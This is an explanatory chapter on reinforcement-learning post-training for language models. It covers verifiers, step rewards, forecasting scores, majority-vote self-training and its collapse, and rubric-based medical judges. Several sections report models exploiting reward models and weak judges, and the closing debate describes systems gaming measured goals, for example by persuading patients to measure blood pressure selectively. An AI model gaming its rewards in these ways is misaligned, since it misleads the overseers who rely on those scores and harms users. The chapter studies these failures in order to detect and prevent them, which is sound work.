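Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, describe how researchers disagreed in 2025 about whether training with a checker extends what a model can do. Several studies concluded that reinforcement learning mostly sharpens the starting model, meaning that it makes likely outputs even more likely and produces no solutions the starting model couldn't. One found that sampling from an artificially sharpened starting model could match or outperform reinforcement learning. Others argued that training with a checker does extend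 the model's abilities.

Wu and colleagues provide some evidence for the second view. On their generated arithmetic problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained with correct rewards did better than the best of 16 attempts by the starting model, but Llama3.1-8B-Instruct did not. Sixteen attempts is a modest test, since the starting model might have caught up after a thousand. With that many attempts, however, a model can succeed by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a 63% chance of producing at least one correct answer in 1,000 attempts. Pass@k with such a large k is more meaningful for programs with thorough tests or for formal proofs, which are hard to get right by guessing.

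The two views are closer than they seem, because making each step more reliable can let a model solve problems it almost never solved before. Suppose a problem has ten steps and the model gets each one right half of the time, so it solves the whole problem about 0.1% of the time. If training raises the success rate per step to 95%, the model solves the problem about 60% of the time. Wu and colleagues explain their result in a similar way. They say the model was already good at single steps of arithmetic, and training extended this skill to longer calculations.

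A low initial score doesn't determine how much a model can improve with training either. Mao, Yu and colleagues found two versions of OLMo-2 that each solved 3.5% of a set of generated problems. After the same training with correct rewards, the best runs reached 8.5% for one version and 55% for the other. The earliest versions barely improved even with correct rewards, so how much a model gains from a checker depends heavily on its pre-training.

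Training can also reduce the range of problems a model solves. Gupta and Joshi report that in Zhu and Kang's experiments, training with answer keys made from the model's own mistakes lowered pass@k below the starting model's for every k above 1. Measuring only pass@1 would have missed some of this damage.

### Problems the starting model almost never solves

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove that some problems are out of reach if the checker judges only the final result. In their setting, each problem has exactly one correct response, N tokens long, with k possible tokens at each position. If the starting model has a probability α of writing it, the number of verdicts needed to bring the error down to ε is roughly

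(1/α + 1/ε) / γ²,

where γ measures how clearly the right tokens stand out from the wrong ones. This is manageable when α is 10%. But a model that can only guess has α = 1/kᴺ, so the number of verdicts can grow exponentially with the length of the response.

A combination lock with six digits shows the problem. If the lock only opens or stays shut, a thief may need a million attempts. If it clicks after each correct digit, at most 60 are enough. Rewards for individual steps work like the clicks. With a verdict after every token, the number needed is at most about

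(Nk + 1/ε) / γ²,

which grows only in proportion to the length. The starting model no longer needs a reasonable chance of writing the whole response. It only needs a reasonable chance of getting the next token right when everything before it is correct.

The theorem also applies to a whole set of problems. If the starting model has practically no chance of solving 10% of them, reducing the overall error below 10% can take exponentially many verdicts. In a small experiment with artificial data, success rates that started near zero stayed there when only the final result earned a reward, but rose with step rewards.

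These are worst-case results for a simplified model in which only the last layer learns. Real problems usually have many correct solutions, and a model can learn steps on short problems that it later uses on long ones. The proof for step rewards also assumes that every step is judged correctly, but policies have learned to exploit models that score steps. Tests for individual functions and formal proofs of intermediate results come closer to meeting that assumption.

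Before training, the designer can sample 1,000 attempts at a hard problem. If none succeeds, the true success rate is probably below 0.3%, in which case at least 97% of groups of eight attempts will contain no success. Adding shorter problems, example solutions or checks on intermediate steps then makes more sense than training for longer.

### What each control rules out

| Control | Explanation it tests | Result that counts against this explanation |
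|---|---|---|
| Random reward | Clipping, model strength or another effect of training raised the score regardless of the verdicts | Random rewards bring a much smaller average gain |
| Format reward | The model only learned to present its answers properly | Rewarding the format brings a much smaller gain |
| New problems | The model recalled answers from a contaminated benchmark | The gain is about as large on new problems |
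| Second model family | The gain depends on a habit or training data peculiar to one family | The checker beats random rewards in both families |
| Independent scorer, with a fair prompt for the starting model | The model exploited the checker, or the test understated its initial ability | The gain remains under the new scorer and the better prompt |
| Many attempts | Training only made existing solutions more frequent | The trained model still leads after many attempts, on tasks that are hard to solve by luck |
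| Training on human labels | Human labels would have worked just as well | The copy trained with the checker does better on the independent score |

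## Decide what to do where nothing can be checked

For some tasks, no test suite, answer key, proof or document can determine during training whether an output is good. The designer's options depend on why the check is missing.

| Why there is no check | Example | Available choices |
|---|---|---|
| The truth arrives later | Will a bill become law by June? | Wait, train on past questions or run an experiment |
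| A check covers only part of the task | 10,000 mathematics problems, of which 2,000 have answer keys | Use the model's own majority vote for the rest and check some of those votes |
| Only expert opinion exists | Is this good advice for a patient? | Have experts write criteria, have a judge score them, and also compare whole answers |
| People want different things | Should feedback on a poem be blunt or gentle? | Ask each user, or choose a rule and check whether outputs follow it |

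A treatment plan can belong in several rows at once, because recovery takes months, doctors disagree about the best plan, and patients differ in the risks they will accept. Whichever row a task is in, the designer can also leave it out of reinforcement learning.

### When the truth arrives later

A model can learn to forecast by giving probabilities for events and receiving a reward once the outcome is known. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes such training for a 14-billion-parameter model. The reward is the negative Brier score,

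−(p − y)²,

where p is the forecast and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. This reward favors honest probabilities. If an event has a 70% chance, a forecast of 70% loses 0.21 on average, while 50% loses 0.25 and 100% loses 0.30.

The reported gains are modest. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that training on outcomes improved Brier scores by 5–10%, which would lower a score of 0.20 to between 0.18 and 0.19. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compares several reward formulas on 965 new questions. Every trained version had a better Brier score than the starting model, and its probabilities matched the actual frequencies more closely. The improvement in Brier score was significant at the 1% level for four formulas and at the 5% level for a fifth. Training on either the Brier or the logarithmic score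 gave the best result on that same score. The runs also generated different numbers of tokens, so small differences between formulas may have other causes.

*Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* warns that long training on outcomes can push forecasts towards 0% or 100%. One possible cause is the way GRPO calculates advantages. Suppose an event has a 70% chance and a group contains two forecasts, 60% and 80%. Both are 10 percentage points from the true probability, so training should favour neither. The table shows the advantage of the 80% forecast.

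| Calculation | Event happens | Event doesn't happen | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract the group's mean | +0.06 | −0.14 | 0 |
| Also divide by the standard deviation | +1 | −1 | +0.4 |

The division removes the larger penalty for being confidently wrong, so training favors the more extreme forecast on average. Leaving out the division, as Dr. GRPO does, avoids this.

The designer also has to choose between live and past questions. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes training on live questions for eight consecutive days and testing each day's model on the same 500 questions. Accuracy generally improved from day to day. The outcomes of live questions can't be in the model's training data, but waiting for them favors questions that resolve quickly.

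Forecasting questions about past events give immediate rewards and are available in the tens of thousands. Xu and colleagues warn in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) that the outcomes of these questions may appear in the pre-training data, and they recommend a final test on questions that were still open during training. They also warn that rewarding a single outcome can teach a model to write reasoning that rationalizes the result. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026) offers a set of past events that a model can forecast as of several dates, without access to the outcome or market prices.

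Laboratory experiments can supply facts that nobody could work out from a proposal, such as whether a new molecule binds to a protein. Training on such experiments is difficult because it requires so many measurements. DeepSeek-R1-Zero received about 5.3 million verdicts over 10,400 steps. If each measurement cost $20 and each step's batch took three days (both invented figures), a run of that size would cost about $106 million and last 85 years.

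A more realistic plan is to train against a cheap simulation or predictor and check it with laboratory measurements. At the same price of $20 each, 500 measurements would cost $10,000. The designer should use many of them to test the outputs that the predictor scores highest, because its exploitable errors will show up there. Measurements can be wrong too, so some need repeating.

### Why a majority vote can give mostly correct rewards

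When problems lack answer keys, the model can supply its own. In *TTRL* (test-time reinforcement learning), Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) sampled 64 answers per question and treated the most common one as the key. They then trained on 32 of those answers, giving a reward of 1 to each that matched the key. The questions came from the benchmarks themselves, without the answers.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024 and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500, but fell from 29.1% to 27.7% on GPQA. Some of the gain may not come from the votes, since random rewards also raised the same model's scores on both mathematics benchmarks. Llama-3.1-8B, which random rewards seldom help, also improved on MATH-500, from 48.6% to 63.7%.

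At the start of training on AIME 2024, only 37% of the majority answers were right, but 92% of the rewards based on them were correct. Suppose the right answer to a question is 204. Of 16 sampled answers, two are 110, one is 204, and the other 13 are all different and wrong. The most common answer, 110, becomes the answer key. The 13 other wrong answers don't match it and correctly get a reward of 0, so 13 of the 16 rewards are correct even though the key is wrong.

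When the majority answer is right, every reward is right. The majority was right on 37% of the questions, so an overall reward accuracy of 92% means that about 13% of the rewards were wrong on the other 63% of questions (0.37 + 0.63 × 0.87 = 0.92). This is plausible because the model's wrong answers were so scattered. The most common answer to a question made up only 16.6% of the answers on average.

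The 92% is only a small improvement over rejecting every answer, which would have been correct about 87% of the time because the model got only about 13% of its answers right. In the example, the vote acts as an answer key that contains the model's own mistake, so training on that question reinforces the mistake.

The improvement must therefore come mainly from questions where the majority is right, and from skills that carry over to the others. On AMC, another mathematics benchmark, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average accuracy after training was more than 20 points higher than its majority-vote accuracy before training. Gains shrank as problems got harder, from 45 points on the easiest of MATH-500's five difficulty levels to 17 on the hardest.

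### Why longer training collapses

Each update makes the majority answer more common, whether or not it is right. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) derives how far this can go. If p is the probability of the majority answer and β the strength of the penalty for drifting from the current model, the best policy for one round of rewards has

p′ = p e^(1/β) / (p e^(1/β) + 1 − p).

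With β = 1, an answer that starts at 30% probability would rise to 54%, 76%, 90% and 96% over four rounds. Real updates make only part of this change each round. But if the majority answer stays the same and every update raises its probability, that probability eventually approaches 100%.

Growing agreement among the model's answers also removes the accuracy that came from scattered mistakes. The following calculation holds the share of correct majority answers at 37% and assumes that the model never answers the other questions correctly.

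| Share of answers that match a wrong majority | Share of all rewards that are correct |
|---|---|
| 13% | 92% |
| 50% | 69% |
| 90% | 43% |
| 100% | 37% |

In a good run, the model improves quickly enough that more of the majority answers become correct. Otherwise, the rewards get worse as the model becomes more confident.

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* shows this pattern in a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on about 17,000 problems. The model at first kept up with a copy that used the true answers, but later its training reward continued to rise while its accuracy fell. Even the most stable settings led to collapse after about 1,000 steps. Gupta and Joshi report that in one run the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within roughly 260 steps.

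Other rewards based on the model's own confidence failed in different ways. Rewarding the probability of the whole answer led to very short answers, because every extra token lowers that probability. Rewarding low uncertainty per token led to repetition.

Training remained stable over 600 steps with 32 or 128 problems but not with 512 or more. In three repetitions, all the runs with 512 problems collapsed and none of those with 32 did. The smaller sets also changed the model less overall. Majority voting therefore suits a small, fixed set of questions better than general training.

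Average accuracy can hide the damage. Gupta and Joshi describe a study of three models in which pass@1 stayed level or rose, even though 21.6% of problems went from solved to unsolved and only 0.7% were newly solved. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes measuring the share of answers that match the majority answer and how often the majority answer changes, neither of which requires an answer key.

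Sampling more answers has the same limit as adding more labelers. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates cases where a small sample misses the model's most likely answer from cases where that answer is wrong. A larger sample corrects only the first kind of error.

### Repairing the vote with a few outside checks

In *JURY-RL* (2026), Chen, Fu and colleagues took the majority answer from each group of eight outputs and tried to prove it in Lean. If the proof succeeded, every output with that answer got a reward of 1. Each group therefore needed only one check. They trained three models on 7,500 mathematics problems and averaged the results over nine benchmarks.

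| Reward | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 23.95 | 28.01 | 29.48 |
| Majority vote | 32.64 | 30.92 | 41.42 |
| Proof check; majority rewarded if the proof fails | 28.26 | 30.55 | 34.16 |
| Proof check; no reward if the proof fails | 33.48 | 30.63 | 43.23 |
| Proof check with a special fallback | 35.40 | 31.85 | 43.90 |
| True answers | 35.56 | 31.53 | 43.90 |

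With the fallback, the proof check did about as well as the true answers, scoring 35.40 against 35.56 on the smallest model.

Small differences in the table may be unreliable, however. The method in the third row rewards the majority answer whether or not the proof succeeds, which, as described, is the same reward as the plain majority vote. Yet it scored 4.4 and 7.3 points lower on the two Qwen models. Chen, Fu and colleagues attribute the gap to reinforcing false agreement, but that applies equally to both methods. Variation between runs or an undescribed difference in the setup seems a more likely cause.

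Unexpectedly, the fallback mostly promotes the runner-up answer, although nothing shows that it is right. Suppose four of eight answers are 12, two are 15, one is 18 and one is 20, and Lean finds no proof of 12. With the published settings, each 15 gets an advantage of +1.46, the 18 and the 20 each get −1.37, and each 12 gets −0.04. The fallback may help by keeping the model from settling on one answer. The trained models also did better than those trained on true answers when given several attempts at each mathematics problem.

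Labeling a minority of the problems can also work. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers chose the problems selectively, but not when they chose them at random. For a set of 17,000 problems, that would be 3,400 labels. It seems sensible to start with problems where a strong majority of answers agree but another model disputes the majority answer, since training would quickly reinforce an undetected mistake there.

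Even a weak check can help if it is used only to weight answers in a vote. In another study in the survey, 25% to 39% of the answers a tool-based checker accepted were right. Giving accepted answers more weight beat plain majority voting in all 15 comparisons, but discarding rejected answers made results worse.

### When only expert opinion exists

Medical questions often have no single right answer, but doctors can describe what a good answer should contain. A rubric lists these criteria and gives each a weight. A language model judges which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the total weight of those criteria divided by the total weight of all the criteria.

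Suppose a patient asks whether ibuprofen is safe with a blood thinner. One criterion requires the answer to warn about bleeding and to recommend asking a doctor. Two different things can go wrong:

| Answer | Score | Source of the error | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends asking a doctor but never mentions bleeding | The judge accepts the criterion | The judge | Use a better judge or split the criterion in two |
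| Meets every criterion but also invents a "safe" dose | The judge correctly gives full marks | The rubric | Penalize false statements and compare whole answers |

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues measured both problems in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 12,519 medical prompts, once with GPT-4o-mini as a weak judge and once with GPT-OSS-120B as a strong one. Three leading models from different companies served as a reference panel. Before training, the weak judge accepted a criterion that the panel rejected in 10.3% of its verdicts, and the strong judge did so in 4.8%. These are shares of all verdicts, so they can't be used directly in the formula for J.

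Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues checked the criteria that the judge had newly begun to credit. They counted a credit as wrong if all three panel members rejected it. The share of new credits that were wrong rose from 39% to 65% under the weak judge but stayed between 15% and 21% under the strong one.

Results were similar on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with criteria written by physicians. With the weak judge, the score peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps, and by step 450 the model had lost a quarter of its gain. With the strong judge, the score was still rising when training ended at 0.316.

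The judges' mistakes fell into three groups of similar size. They marked a criterion with several parts as met when the answer satisfied only some of them (36.0%), inferred content that the answer never stated (34.6%), or accepted content that was only related to what the criterion required (29.4%). The strong judge made far fewer mistakes, but of the same kinds. *MetaRubric* (2026) adds explicit checks that the required information is present, and reports better results on medical tasks than with a fixed rubric.

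Training with a stronger judge did not make up for the rubric's flaws. When a panel of three models used the rubric, it preferred the model trained with the strong judge on 85.8% of medical prompts. When the panel compared whole answers without the rubric, it preferred the untrained model on 78.4%.

| Quality | Change after training with the strong judge |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
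| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

The rubrics' content is a likely explanation. About 90% of the weight rewarded answers for including something, and less than 9% depended on avoiding errors or unwanted content. During training, answers became longer and contained more claims, including more false ones. This is a correlation, and Mahmoud and colleagues did not retrain with a more balanced rubric. They also trained each version only once and used models instead of doctors to compare the whole answers.

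Where the criteria come from also matters. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which rubrics written without reference answers led to a HealthBench score of 32.0, compared with 35.9 for rubrics written with them.

To detect judge mistakes during training, *Rubric Dropout* (2026) recommends scoring the same outputs with the training judge and a stronger one every 20 steps. A constant gap between their scores may be a harmless difference in strictness, but a growing gap suggests that the policy is exploiting the training judge. This comparison can't reveal a bad rubric, because both judges use the same one. To detect a bad rubric, the designer needs experts to compare whole answers without seeing the criteria.

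Developers can also test the judge directly against experts. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes such a test on HealthBench, using 60,896 physician labels for 29,511 response-criterion pairs.

### Training on something that can be checked instead

A designer might train a model on mathematics and hope that better reasoning carries over to medicine or law. Chen, Fu and colleagues found some support for transfer when they trained models only on mathematics and tested other skills too. The table shows scores before and after training on the true answers.

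| Benchmark | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench (writing programs) | 4.6 → 14.8 | 3.0 → 7.1 | 4.6 → 12.8 |
| CRUX (working out what code does) | 7.5 → 33.7 | 24.7 → 32.5 | 27.4 → 53.7 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 33.7 → 38.7 | 54.4 → 50.2 | 40.6 → 41.5 |
| MMLU-Pro (questions from many subjects) | 33.6 → 39.4 | 32.0 → 34.3 | 44.0 → 45.1 |

Eleven of the twelve scores rose, with the largest gains in code, but correct verdicts didn't always cause the gains. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 11.9 on LiveCodeBench and 53.2 on CRUX when it was rewarded only for its own confidence, almost the same as with true answers. Verdicts mattered more for Qwen3-1.7B, which reached only 18.7 on CRUX when rewarded for confidence alone.

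All four benchmarks also have answers that a script can check, so the results provide little evidence about tasks whose answers can't be checked. Other evidence is less encouraging. DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned competition mathematics without becoming a good assistant, and the strict factuality reward that Wang, Yang and colleagues tested made a model worse at creative writing.

Errors in the checker can also harm performance outside the training task. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which Llama-3.2-3B's score on ARC-C, a set of science questions, dropped from 73.9 to 43.9 after training with artificial errors in mathematics rewards.

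Whether gains on checkable tasks transfer therefore needs to be tested for each new use. Experts can compare answers from before and after training without knowing which is which. The comparison should also include answers from a copy of the model trained with random rewards.

### When people want different things

Suppose 60% of users want blunt feedback on their poems and 40% want gentle feedback. A reward model trained on everyone's choices will score blunt feedback slightly higher. A policy that maximizes this reward will be blunt with everybody and suit only 60% of users. More labels would measure the split more precisely but wouldn't solve this problem, because the other 40% have a different preference and aren't making labeling errors.

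When each user gets a separate answer, asking users what they prefer is usually the best solution. If their stated preferences are right 90% of the time, following them would suit 90% of users. A judge can then check whether the feedback matches the request, which is much easier than deciding which style is better.

Some outputs have to serve everyone, such as a public summary of a dispute over a new road. Someone has to decide what makes such an output good, for example that the summary must give each side's main argument and the evidence for it. A checker can test whether the summary follows this rule, but no measurement can show that the rule is right. The designer should therefore publish the rule and say who chose it. The designer should also record which groups the labelers come from, because a change in the mix could otherwise reverse the majority without anyone noticing.

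### Rewards from the world or from people

The distinction between measuring success and deciding what success means is central to a dispute about how AI systems should learn. David Silver and Richard Sutton (2025) argue for grounded rewards, which come from an action's consequences in the world. Their main objection to human ratings, quoted in *[Notes] Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), is that if an expert has to approve an action before anyone sees its consequences, the system can't discover a strategy that the expert undervalues. They call this limit an "impenetrable ceiling".

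Games provide the clearest support. AlphaZero surpassed human players because the rules determined who had won, so nobody had to approve its moves. The same could happen in engineering. An expert may reject an odd-looking battery design that lasts twice as long, but a test would show that it works. In a talk reported by Physics World, Silver made the related argument that giving a system human knowledge leaves open how it can learn to solve problems for itself.

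Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replies in *"The Era of Experience" Has an Unsolved Technical Alignment Problem* that such rewards do not capture what people want. For example, a health system might be rewarded for lowering a patient's measured blood pressure. The measurement is real, and a doctor's opinion doesn't limit how far the system can lower it. But the system could earn the same reward with a drug that leaves the patient too dizzy to drive, or by persuading the patient to measure only on calm mornings. Better measurement would solve neither problem, because the patient wants to be healthy, and blood pressure is only part of health.

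In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes argues that this kind of failure will become more serious in future systems that rely more on reinforcement learning. Today's language models learn a lot about people's intentions from text, but a reward function is written in code. It's hard to write code that covers everything a person would object to, and a more capable system will find more of the gaps.

A supporter of grounded rewards can answer that people still choose the measurements and can change them when the results disappoint. The patient could add a measure of dizziness, for example. People would then use their judgement to set the goal, not to judge individual actions, where it limits discovery. Commercial pressure may also help. One commenter on Byrnes's post leans towards thinking that developers will have to solve reward gaming anyway to reach extreme capabilities.

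But if the reward changes according to how satisfied people are, the system can gain by influencing their satisfaction. This brings back the weaknesses of human labels, including the possibility that training makes people err more often.

Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether people can recognize a bad goal and correct it before the system does serious harm. They plausibly can when the system is designing a battery, because a new test can reveal a missed fire risk before anyone sells the design. This is less plausible when the harm appears years later or the system can affect what people see. In those cases, the designer can limit what the system may do on its own and have people who don't depend on the reward review the results.
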